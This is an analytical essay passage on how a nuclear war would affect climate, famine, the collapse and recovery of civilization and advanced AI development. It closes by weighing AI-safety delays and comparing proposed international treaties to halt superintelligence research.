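The fires can give off many times more material than the mushroom cloud contains, and their effect on the climate depends on how high the smoke rises. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, which begins about 12 kilometers up at middle latitudes, because there is almost no rain there. Soot can also absorb sunlight and warm the air around it, which then rises and carries the soot higher. Smoke from wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020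 reached the stratosphere this way. It lasted for many months even though it contained at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, far less than the millions of tonnes that studies of nuclear war usually assume.

According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), temperatures would begin to fall within weeks and reach their lowest point two or three years after the war. Crops would then have less light, warmth and rain, and many would freeze or fail to ripen. Jehn wrote the review for a United Nations panel with help from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies emergency food.

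Soot would also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. This would cause deaths from skin cancer, though famine could kill far more people. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, some decades later.

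### How many people might starve

The best-known famine estimates come from Lili Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries. They simulated different amounts of soot in the stratosphere and estimated how much food each country would have. The world's croplands cooled by up to 1.5°C with 5 million tonnes of soot and by up to 14.8°C with 150 million tonnes. During the last ice age, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than today.

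The first five rows of the table are wars between India and Pakistan. The last is a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, in which weapons also hit China.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed directly | Change in the world's food supply in year 2 | People without food at the end of year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
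| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

News reports often say that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people. That figure comes from the fourth and fifth rows, which assume weapons almost seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) says only that India could have such weapons, because it tested a weapon of nearly 50 kilotons in 1998.

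The last column also depends on how people respond. Xia and colleagues assume that people eat all stored food in the first year and that countries then stop trading food. In their model, half of the grain that now feeds animals goes to people, and the rest still feeds animals. Each country gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to the others. Farmers do not switch to hardier crops, and nobody produces emergency food. The model uses the 2010 population of 6.7 billion and does not subtract people killed by the explosions.

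Some of these assumptions probably make the estimate too high, especially the lack of adaptation. Others probably make it too low. In the model, farmers have as much fuel and fertilizer as before the war, there is no radioactive contamination, and food is rationed more efficiently than any real government could manage.

Nearly all the famine in the first row comes from the assumed end of trade. People have 14% more food than before the war, because they now eat grain that used to go to animals, yet 255 million go without. According to the same model, if the food trade ended without a war and farmers kept feeding their animals as usual, about 5% of the world's people, or some 350 million, would lack food.

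Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to livestock, wasted nothing and shared the food equally. With 150 million tonnes, equal sharing would not be enough. A 77% cut in available calories would leave roughly 650 calories a day per person, about a third of what people need to stay active and maintain their weight.

### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

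Xia and colleagues started their simulations with soot already in the stratosphere and did not model the burning cities, so their results depend on whether real fires would put that soot there.

Two groups have reached very different conclusions about the effects of a war in which India and Pakistan drop 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on each other's cities. Robock, Toon and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, estimated how much smoke the cities would produce and used a climate model to find that it would make the world cooler and drier for years. Modern cities contain a great deal that can burn, and the strong subtropical sun would heat the smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere.

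In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fireball, the spreading fire and the rising smoke at one site, then used the result in a global climate model. The hundred fires in their main case produced about 3.2 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. The simulated temperature changes were small and short-lived, mostly around the Arctic.

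One likely reason is the site, an area around a country club in Atlanta. As Redfern and colleagues note, Robock's group estimates that the target area contained only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimeter, compared with an average of 0.91 over the whole simulated area. Evidence from the Second World War suggests that a firestorm needs about 4 grams, but this threshold is approximate, since an earlier simulation of the Hamburg firestorm used about 2.6. In a firestorm, many fires merge and their heat drives a powerful column of air upward, which carries smoke much higher than a fire pushed along the ground by wind does.

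Robock's group also objected to the simulation's wind, dry air and short fire. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos scientists answered that the surface wind had been weak enough for a firestorm. They also repeated the simulation with more fuel. The most fuel-rich case, with more than 72 grams per square centimeter, produced 23.8 million tonnes of soot, of which 1.5 million reached the stratosphere. That is more than seven times the original amount but less than a third of the 5 million tonnes in the first row of the table. About 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere in both the original and the most fuel-rich simulations, so the groups disagree about how smoke rises as well as how much fuel there is.

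Moisture may explain part of this difference. When water vapor in a smoke plume condenses into cloud, it releases heat that pushes the plume higher. The Los Alamos scientists acknowledged that they had left this out and that including it would take more work. Redfern and colleagues, who include Toon, varied the wind, humidity and stability of the air in 16 simulated fires and found that moisture did the most to raise the smoke. But their model didn't include rain washing soot out of the air, an omission that would overstate the smoke's danger. They also simulated burning logging debris, which provides far less fuel than a city.

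A third group, Wagman and colleagues (2020) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a result between the other two in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, which simulated fires with different amounts of fuel. ZME Science reports that fires in dense city centers cooled the world by 1°C to 1.5°C, while suburban fires had little or no effect. The soot affected the climate for about four years, compared with eight to 15 in earlier studies. This suggests that Los Alamos was right about its suburb and that Robock's group was right to expect more cooling from a dense city, though perhaps not for as long.

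### What the official reviews conclude

The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no models of its own and did not estimate the damage from any particular war. It found that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosion to the effects on society, and that fires and human behavior are among the least certain parts. Nobody has good maps of how much fuel modern cities contain or knows how much soot rain would remove. The committee called for different research groups to run the same scenarios on their own models and compare the results, as climate scientists do for global warming.

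It also proposed more realistic scenarios of one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. The largest uses fewer than half as many weapons as the last row of Xia's table. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire all their weapons, but the committee thought they were more likely to fire about half. Soot might not fall in proportion to the number of weapons, however. In Xia's table, 500 weapons on Indian and Pakistani cities produce almost a third as much soot as 4,400 in the larger war, so where the weapons land may matter more than their number.

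In December 2024, the United Nations set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. Its report is due in 2027, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The last UN study of the climate effects came out in 1988. Jehn warns that the newer evidence is thinner than the number of papers suggests, because many of them rely on the same few climate simulations. Critics have called the Robock group's assumptions too pessimistic, but independent scientists cannot easily check the Los Alamos results because the data and code are hard to obtain.

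### Mass death, industrial collapse and extinction

A war could kill billions without destroying industry everywhere, and industry could collapse without humanity dying out. The evidence for each outcome is different.

The evidence for mass death is the strongest, because it does not depend entirely on soot. Explosions and fires cause the 360 million direct deaths in the largest war. The countries under attack also make much of the world's fertilizer and pesticide, and their factories would stop producing it. Jehn cites research suggesting that the loss of such supplies could reduce food production by up to 70%, and part of that reduction would add to the losses from cooling. A general nuclear war could therefore cause widespread famine even if Los Alamos is right about the smoke.

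In an industrial collapse, the survivors could no longer run large power grids and factories or trade over long distances. Researchers know much less about this. Jehn expects long blackouts and a steep fall in industrial production in the countries hit by nuclear weapons, and severe trade disruption elsewhere. In a severe nuclear winter, deeper frost could damage water pipes across much of the Northern Hemisphere, and sea ice could close several important ports. But economists have hardly studied what would follow, and the National Academies consider the behavior of frightened people and governments too unpredictable to forecast with confidence.

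Human extinction is much less likely, because it would require killing virtually everyone in every environment where people live. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the research, concludes that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction directly, although it would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. Even Xia's worst case leaves enough food for about 1.4 billion people. The model would have to be wrong by an enormous margin in every habitable region for nobody to survive.

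Some uncertainty remains because most climate simulations stop after 15 or 20 years. The National Academies mention that changes in snow and ice might set off long-lasting ice-age conditions. Jehn also cites a study in which nuclear war causes a mass extinction of other species. Either would make life much harder, but people have lived through ice ages with far simpler tools. A nuclear war could more plausibly erase the richer future by causing a collapse from which the survivors never recover, and famine models cannot show how likely that is.

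### Where people could still grow food

Australia does best in the largest war Xia models. Wheat would supply almost half of the country's calories once trade stopped, and its wheat harvests rise or fall only slightly in the model. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. The food supply falls by about 99% in the United States, China and Russia, and by 65% in India.

Crop yields in New Zealand would be between 39% and 92% of normal, depending on the amount of soot, according to figures in *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*. New Zealand could still struggle, because its farms depend on imported fuel and its hospitals on imported medicines. Many refugees might also arrive in New Zealand and Australia. The model's good result for Australia depends mainly on one crop, and the model does not account for a fertilizer shortage.

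Other countries might save many people with emergency food. Farmers could plant cold-tolerant crops where it had become too cool for the usual ones. Coastal countries could grow seaweed, and factories could grow edible microbes in tanks. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines how such foods could make up a balanced diet even with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. Jehn describes research suggesting that rapid adaptation, continued trade and food aid could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths Xia estimates.

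"Potentially all" is best read as an upper limit. The world stores only about nine months' worth of food, so people would have to expand new food sources very quickly. The factories also need electricity and equipment that the war might have destroyed. Jehn thinks cooperation would be harder to achieve than the technology, and admits that almost nobody has studied how to keep countries trading after a nuclear war. Researchers have not finished testing how crops grow in such dim light. Xia's estimate shows what could happen if governments responded badly, and the optimistic research shows what could happen if they responded extremely well, but neither estimates how likely those outcomes are.

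### Why AI would be hard to restart

A Taiwan war would stop most production of advanced chips, but power stations, toolmakers and farms elsewhere would still work, so people could build new fabs. After a general nuclear war, they would have to repair everything at once, and each repair would depend on others. An electricity company might need new transformers from a factory that had no electricity. Ships could not deliver copper for the transformers without fuel and an open port, and the workers could not continue for long without food.

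People who study nuclear war call such chains of failure "cascading" effects. Speakers at a June 2026 meeting of scientists and arms-control experts described global supply chains as fragile, according to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026). The chip industry is especially vulnerable because it depends on so many specialized suppliers. Suppose a chip factory needs 50 irreplaceable suppliers, and each has a 90% chance of surviving a war. If each survives or fails independently, the chance that all 50 survive is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If each has a 99% chance, the chance that all 50 survive is only about 61%.

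Real suppliers in the same country would often survive or fail together, so a whole network is more likely to survive than this calculation suggests. Manufacturers might also find substitutes or use stored parts. Still, the example shows why a fab can stop working even if most of its suppliers survive.

In Xia's largest war, no weapons fall on Taiwan or the Netherlands, so TSMC's fabs and the ASML factories that build their most advanced machines might remain standing. Both would still need materials, parts and skilled staff from abroad, and the fabs would produce few chips if nobody could supply or repair them. The American companies that help maintain the fabs' equipment would be in a country under attack, and the food supply in France, close to the Netherlands, would fall by about 99%.

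Existing AI systems might last longer. Copies of the model weights would probably survive somewhere, and a data center in Australia could run them as long as it had electricity and working equipment. It could not easily replace chips that failed, because Australia does not make advanced ones. Greenhouses and food factories would also compete for the electricity, and a government would probably put food first even if it considered AI useful for planning the recovery.

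The earlier estimate that strikes on compute would delay advanced AI by one to five years therefore does not apply to a general nuclear war. That estimate depends on researchers surviving and a rich government paying for replacement chips. The growth model's estimate that half of an output gap closes in 13 years doesn't apply either, because it depends on people continuing to invest the same share of their income, which they can't do if they are starving.

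### A few detonations

A war with only a few nuclear explosions would be very different. Under the assumptions behind the first row of Xia's table, each 15-kiloton weapon puts about 50,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and kills an average of 270,000 people. Three such weapons on cities would kill around 800,000 people but produce only 3% as much soot as the full hundred. If the cooling shrank in proportion, croplands would cool by less than 0.05°C, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in the weather.

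Nobody could count on a nuclear war stopping after a few weapons, but if it did, the damage to AI would depend mainly on where they fell. Destroying an important chipmaking city could have the same effect on chip supply as a war over Taiwan and kill far more people, but most of the world's suppliers would still be available to help rebuild. Fear might do wider harm, because governments could ban food exports and insurers could refuse to cover ships even though most farms and ports were undamaged.

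The dispute over soot matters most for wars between these extremes, such as the National Academies' scenario in which regional powers exchange 150 warheads. If Los Alamos is right, such a war would devastate the countries that fought it but have little effect on harvests elsewhere. If Robock's group is right, harvests would shrink around the world for years, and hundreds of millions of people far from the fighting could starve if countries stopped selling one another food. Most of the people and factories behind advanced AI would survive in either case, unless the war or the food crisis spread.

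## Could humanity return to the same future after a collapse?

The few people who have studied this question think humanity would probably rebuild, but they can't say whether it would take a century or tens of thousands of years. Luisa Rodriguez made the most detailed estimate, in research funded by the Forethought Foundation. In a rough draft written in 2019 and 2020, she put the odds of eventually regaining today's technology at 97% to 99.99%. When she posted it more than two years later, she said that parts of it were probably wrong and that she now thought lasting stagnation was somewhat more likely.

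The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even after losing 99% of its people. The book's online *End Notes* give much of his evidence. The two views are not independent, since he gave guidance on her project. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), groups a collapse without recovery with extinction, because either would lock humanity into a bad future.

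Collapse here means that nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government stop working at once for more than six months. How much people then lose also affects their chances of recovery. A comment on *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront* distinguishes between losing industry, losing science and losing farming. People who still farm and read would have far less to rebuild than people who hunt for their food.

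### How few people could start again

In a separate study of extinction, Rodriguez writes that 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes might be enough to repopulate the Earth. She notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although this population has higher rates of some inherited diseases. Xia's worst famine case leaves enough food for about 1.4 billion people, more than a million times Rodriguez's upper figure.

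One of her cases is a nuclear war that kills 90% of humanity and causes a nuclear winter. Famine and fighting might then reduce the 800 million survivors to as few as hundreds of thousands, but she thinks extinction is very unlikely. If nuclear and biological weapons left only 800,000 people alive, she would still consider extinction fairly unlikely. She thinks the odds of extinction pass 50% somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

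Much of her confidence comes from how scattered the survivors would be. If 800,000 people lived in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% risk, the chance is 45%, although she thinks a group that large would face a risk of at most 90%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the groups' fates are unrelated. If there were also a 5% chance of a disaster that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. She acknowledges that shared dangers would make her figures too low.

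Survivors would need food while they learned to live without shops. One estimate is that leftover food and supplies would last between a year and a decade or more, and between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. But well-equipped European explorers have starved in places where local people lived comfortably. A search of a popular survival handbook found almost all the facts that would have saved them, though skills such as seal hunting are harder to practise than to read about.

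### Farms, scrap and books

People in several separate regions began farming within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez infers that farming depends more on a stable climate than on a rare discovery, and she expects survivors to restart it within years wherever the climate allowed. They would have crops that earlier farmers had bred, and could make fertilizer from manure, wood ash and crushed bones. If they did this well, one farmer could feed five other people, freeing them for other work.

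Survivors could melt down metal from ruined cities instead of mining and smelting ore. They could also salvage tools that took a long time to develop. Toolmakers needed 200 to 300 years of small improvements to cut the first precise metal screw thread, but anyone who salvages a good one can use it to make many more. During the Bosnian War, civilians built floating generators from car alternators. Salvage would get harder with time. Modern reinforced concrete starts to degrade after only 20 years, according to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, so many buildings could eventually collapse onto their contents.

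Survivors would also have books. By Rodriguez's count, about 700,000 of the world's 2.6 million libraries are in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. MacAskill's notes give a more cautious figure of at least 230,000, based on limited data. Even if the lower figure is right, it is hard to imagine a war that destroyed every chemistry textbook.

After watching the first nuclear test, Harvard's president, James Conant, worried about whether humanity could recover from a collapse. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Rodriguez reproduces, Ord describes how Conant asked the university's chief librarian about microfilming the record of civilization and burying copies around the country. The librarian drew up a rough plan to copy 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the plan because they feared causing a panic and expected libraries in university towns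 to survive anyway.

### Industry began only once

Farming began independently many times, but industrialization did so only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. It is hard to judge from one case how likely another would be. Goods and ideas already moved so widely by then that other countries copied Britain before they could industrialize on their own, so the lack of a second case does not show that industrialization is unlikely.

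Historians disagree about whether earlier societies came close to industrializing. China under the Northern Song dynasty, from 960 to 1127, had blast furnaces, water-powered textile machinery and ships that carried hundreds of tons. Some scholars think only bad luck stopped Song China or the Roman Empire from industrializing. Others think Britain needed an unusual combination of cheap coal, high wages, colonies, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded them. MacAskill concedes in his notes that the Americas were not close to industrial technology in 1500, after thousands of years of farming, and that nobody knows whether they would have industrialized without European influence.

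MacAskill replies that survivors would very likely still have knowledge of industrial processes. They could find a drawing of a steam engine, so they would not have to discover that one was possible. Some survivors might reject technology after it had caused a catastrophe, but Rodriguez thinks this would prevent a recovery only if every surviving group refused it for a very long time.

This reply is more convincing for machines than for institutions. Rodriguez expects many laws, political habits and scientific values to survive, since some of today's are centuries or even millennia old. Yet in the study by Federle and colleagues, even wars far smaller than this one left courts less independent and elections less fair. Preserving the text of a constitution doesn't make people with armies obey it. Industry can also grow without liberal institutions, as it did in the Soviet Union. If survivors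 rebuilt their factories but never regained their freedoms, the collapse would have permanently reduced humanity's potential instead of just delaying it.

### Have we used up the easy coal?

British industry grew on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since used much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. According to *Irrecoverable collapse*, easily reached fossil fuels are a one-time endowment, so survivors could not restart industry along its original path. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels*, reports the same concern about the most easily extracted oil. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* makes the broader argument that each civilization uses up resources, which makes it harder for the next one to develop.

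Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a handbook on rebuilding civilization and supervised Rodriguez's draft on recovery, has considered whether anyone could industrialize without these fuels. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* reports his answer as "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult". The main problem is heat, which people need in large amounts to smelt metal and to make glass, concrete and artificial fertilizer. He thinks the best approach might be to burn wood for heat and use renewable sources for electricity.

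But a lot of accessible coal is left. According to MacAskill's notes, surface coal reserves held 7,800 exajoules of energy in 2010 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). The world used about 7,400 exajoules from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980, so survivors could, in principle, repeat 180 years of industrial growth on surface coal alone. One American surface mine, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice as much as all of Great Britain did in 1850.

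The coal would have to be near the survivors. Wyoming's would be of little use to people in New Zealand, but Australia, which keeps the most food in Xia's largest war scenario, has surface coal. If mining continues, a collapse a century from now might leave much less coal, unless the world has switched to other energy by then. MacAskill (2022) was optimistic about recovery "unless we've used up all fossil fuels." He added that Dartnell's essay was the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of.

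Charcoal can replace coal in many uses, and it burns hotter. Growing the trees for it takes a lot of land, which would be plentiful while there were few people but scarcer as the population grew. Hydropower is another option. Argentina and Brazil at first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas instead of coal, though they could buy machinery from countries that had already industrialized. Wind would help less at first. A traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced just over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while supporting the average American's way of life takes about 90,000.

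Depletion therefore looks more likely to slow a first recovery than to prevent it. Rodriguez thinks enough natural resources might remain for one recovery or even a few, but she is much less sure that they would last through many collapses.

### Lost skills and second disasters

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the rest of Australia about 12,000 years ago. Over the following millennia its people lost their more complex tools, and by about 3,500 years ago they had stopped making bone tools. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes such losses to small population size. Most pupils end up a little worse at a skill than their teacher, and a small group has too few exceptional pupils to make up for it.

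A large population with examples to copy can lose skills too. Rodriguez notes that people mostly lost the ability to build in concrete until 1824, although the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing. She replies that modern survivors would have far more books than the Tasmanians or medieval builders had. Books help most with what people can write down, such as how to purify water or rotate crops, and less with skills that people learn by practice. German universities kept most of their textbooks after 1933, yet the departments that lost scientists had still not caught up by 1980.

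A weakened society could also suffer another disaster before it recovered. Rodriguez became more pessimistic mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers. MacAskill's notes are more reassuring. Even with 15°C of warming, temperatures in North America, Europe and China would stay below the levels that kill the major food crops. But surviving crops may still yield poorly, and people who rebuilt by burning coal would warm the planet further.

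Recovery might not last, either, since a first collapse would be evidence that civilization is fragile. In an example from MacAskill, someone is 90% confident that the chance of collapse in a century is 1%, and thinks there is a 10% probability that it is really 40%. Before any collapse, that person puts the overall chance of one at about 5%. After a collapse, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the 40% figure is right from 10% to 82%, and the chance of a second collapse after recovery to about 33%. The inputs are invented, but anyone who is unsure how fragile civilization is should revise their view in the same direction.

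### Where the 97% comes from

Rodriguez takes the roughly 10,000 years between the first farms and the first factories as the average time industrialization would take if history ran again. She then guesses how much faster or slower survivors would industrialize.

| What is different the second time | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Depleted resources and leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
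| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| Combined | about 3 to 90 times |

Multiplying the rows gives the combined range. Dividing 10,000 years by that range gives her best-case estimate of the recovery time, 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain was very lucky to industrialize when it did, she expects the first attempt to take 90,000 years on average, which gives a recovery time of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

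The largest effect in the table comes from institutions, an effect she calls very speculative. Without that row, survivors would be between half and nine times as fast as their ancestors, and her best case would become roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. No data supports the numbers in the table.

The odds of recovery are based partly on data. The survival record of the genus *Homo* suggests that the chance of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 99.6% chance of surviving for 3,700 years and a 96% chance of surviving for 33,000, close to the 97% she gives. She also tries 1 in 14,000 a year, the highest rate compatible with the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*. Her table gives a 32% chance of completing a 33,000-year recovery at that rate, but the correct figure is about 9%. The 1 in 14,000 rate is probably far too high, since the same record suggests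 the true rate is below 1 in 87,000.

But in this calculation, only natural extinction can prevent recovery. Industry is certain to return if people survive long enough, so a society cannot go on farming with hand tools forever. The 97% is therefore the chance that nature does not kill everyone first. It provides little information about the chance of permanent stagnation, which Rodriguez later came to consider more likely.

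### What has to return before chips can

A society could count as recovered and still be far from advanced AI. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilization could cause its own collapse. A society with nuclear weapons but no transistors might meet that definition. That combination is possible, since the first atomic bombs came two years before the first transistor.

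To make chips, survivors would first need enough spare food to support miners, chemists and toolmakers, who would have to produce steel, glass and strong acids. Sulfuric acid would be harder to make than before because people have already dug up most of the easily reached volcanic sulfur, although survivors could use pyrite, a common mineral, instead. They would then need accurate machine tools and a reliable supply of electricity before they could make the vacuum pumps, lenses and extremely pure silicon that even a crude chip requires.

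Survivors would have to make crude chips before good ones, because engineers design each generation on computers that use earlier chips, and the machines in a chip factory also contain chips. It took about 70 years to get from the first transistor, in 1947, to mass production with extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Survivors could avoid some of the dead ends, but fewer people would share the work and buy the products. If 80 million people somehow regained today's average income of about $13,000 a year, one chip factory at TSMC's Arizona price would cost nearly 3% of their annual output, not counting the many other factories that supply it.

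If survivors needed to regain today's population first, that alone could take centuries. Growing from 80 million to 8 billion takes about 460 years at 1% a year. At 0.04%, the average growth rate between 10,000 BC and AD 1700 according to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, it takes about 11,500 years. Survivors probably would not need all 8 billion people, and they could train AI on older chips if they built more of them and had enough electricity.

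Chips that survived the war could save time. They could control machine tools, help engineers design simpler chips, and run an existing AI model to answer questions about metallurgy. These uses wouldn't require a working fab, but failed processors couldn't be replaced without one, so the surviving chips would matter a great deal to a society that restored its industry in 20 years and hardly at all to one that took 500. A failed chip would also be a poor guide to making a new one, because an engineer with a good microscope could see its structure but not the hundreds of steps that produced it.

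Data has a similar problem, because drives and memory chips rarely keep files for centuries. Someone would have to keep copying an AI model's weights onto new drives, which only a working industry can make. Paper lasts longer but holds far less. If archivists rounded every weight to one of 16 values and printed it as a single character, a model with a trillion weights would fill 250 million pages at 4,000 characters a page, as many as the Harvard plan needed for half a million books. Nobody could use the printout without building a powerful computer.

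A few hundred pages explaining how developers trained such models would be more useful. They could spare a recovering society decades of research into algorithms and let it begin training models as soon as it had enough chips.

### Multiplying the two chances

A war would erase the future through collapse only if it caused a collapse and the survivors never recovered. The chance of that outcome is the chance of collapse multiplied by the chance of no recovery after it. The table uses illustrative values for both.

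| Chance that the war causes a collapse | 0.1% chance of no recovery | 3% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 1.5% | 10% |

The 3% matches the bottom of Rodriguez's main range, and the 20% might suit someone who thinks she underestimates stagnation. With a 10% chance of collapse and a 3% chance of no recovery afterward, the chance of erasure is 0.3%. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, that risk is as bad as a three-year delay that was sure to happen.

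Published estimates don't settle either number. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, argues that several scenarios each have more than a 1% chance of causing a collapse within a century. That figure includes the chance that the scenario happens at all, so it is not the chance of collapse once a particular war has begun. It is also a judgment, as is Ord's estimate of about one in six, which covers every kind of existential catastrophe over the next century, from extinction to permanent dystopia.

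If most of the richer future depends on advanced AI, the calculation must also include the chance that survivors eventually build it. Suppose they have a 97% chance of regaining industry, and an industrial society then has a 90% chance of building advanced AI. The chance of both is about 87%, which leaves about a 13% chance of losing that future after a collapse, more than four times the 3% chance of not regaining industry. The 90% is invented, but any doubt that an industrial society would build advanced AI raises the risk of losing that future.

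### A thousand years late

Rome had about a million inhabitants in the first two centuries AD and did not exceed that number until the 1930s. The city recovered, but too late to benefit anyone who lived through its decline.

A collapse followed by a thousand-year recovery would be similar. If humanity's future lasts a billion years and every year counts equally, the delay takes away a millionth of it. For Ord's million-year species, it takes away a tenth of one percent. A 3% chance of never recovering is far worse than either. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* summarizes the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that losing all future generations would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of the people alive. Recovery matters so much to people who accept this argument because those generations still come if the remaining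 1% recover.

If recovery took a thousand years, everyone alive when the war began would be dead more than nine centuries before the recovery was complete. Any cures or wealth that advanced AI eventually brought would come too late for them, their children and their grandchildren. Someone who counts only the interests of people now living would therefore value that future no more than if it never came.

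## Would a future delayed by war be as good?

A delay can make the future better if people use the time to make AI safer. But a war can leave the future permanently worse even if civilization survives, for example by putting AI under military control or giving one government lasting power over the rest of the world. The break-even formula leaves out both effects because it assumes the same future arrives a few years later.

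### When waiting is worth it

Suppose AI built on the present schedule has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The richer future then has a 90% chance of arriving, so its expected value is 0.9 × *V*. A delay of *d* years multiplies *V* by the usual factor, e^(−rd), but it might also cut the risk from 10% to a smaller figure, *q*. The delay does more good than harm if (1 − *q*) × e^(−rd) is greater than 0.9.

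At a discount rate of 1%, a three-year delay is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 7.3%. At 0.1%, bringing it below 9.7% is enough. At 5%, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk. These thresholds are somewhat too strict, because they leave out the lives that extinction would end.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants a much longer delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written by MIRI researchers, proposes a halt that might last decades. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of responding AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

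Nobody can yet adjust an AI system's weights by hand to give it particular goals, so making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, a problem called alignment, may be very hard. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They doubt that AI could quickly do the safety research itself, since early systems may not be capable enough and more capable ones would be more dangerous to rely on. Governments might end the pause once alignment researchers had years of success and agreed on which methods worked.

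In the break-even formula, a 30-year delay removes 26% of the future's value at a 1% discount rate and 3% at a 0.1% rate. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects the halt to eliminate it should accept a 30-year halt only if their discount rate is below about 0.35%. The actual loss would be smaller because the proposal would still allow today's AI systems and new specialized ones, such as those for medical diagnosis.

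### What the treaty proposals would allow

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the agreement, which the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those above 10²². By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the threshold for the ban. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

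A separate proposal, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft would set up an international agency with a 15-member council. Both proposals would let governments use force as a last resort.

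| | MIRI's agreement | If Anyone Builds It's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to develop superintelligence | Credible evidence that a state or other actor is breaking the treaty's limits to develop or deploy superintelligence, or is about to |
| Steps before force, except in emergencies | Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, an appeal to the UN Security Council | The same |
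| Force allowed | Targeted cyber or military action | Cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, military action against AI hardware and the facilities that directly support it |
| When it must stop | When the targeted activities cease | When the agency certifies that they have ceased, the owner gives up or destroys the equipment, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed |
| Who reviews it | A council that starts with only the United States and China and decides by consensus | The 15-member council, by majority |

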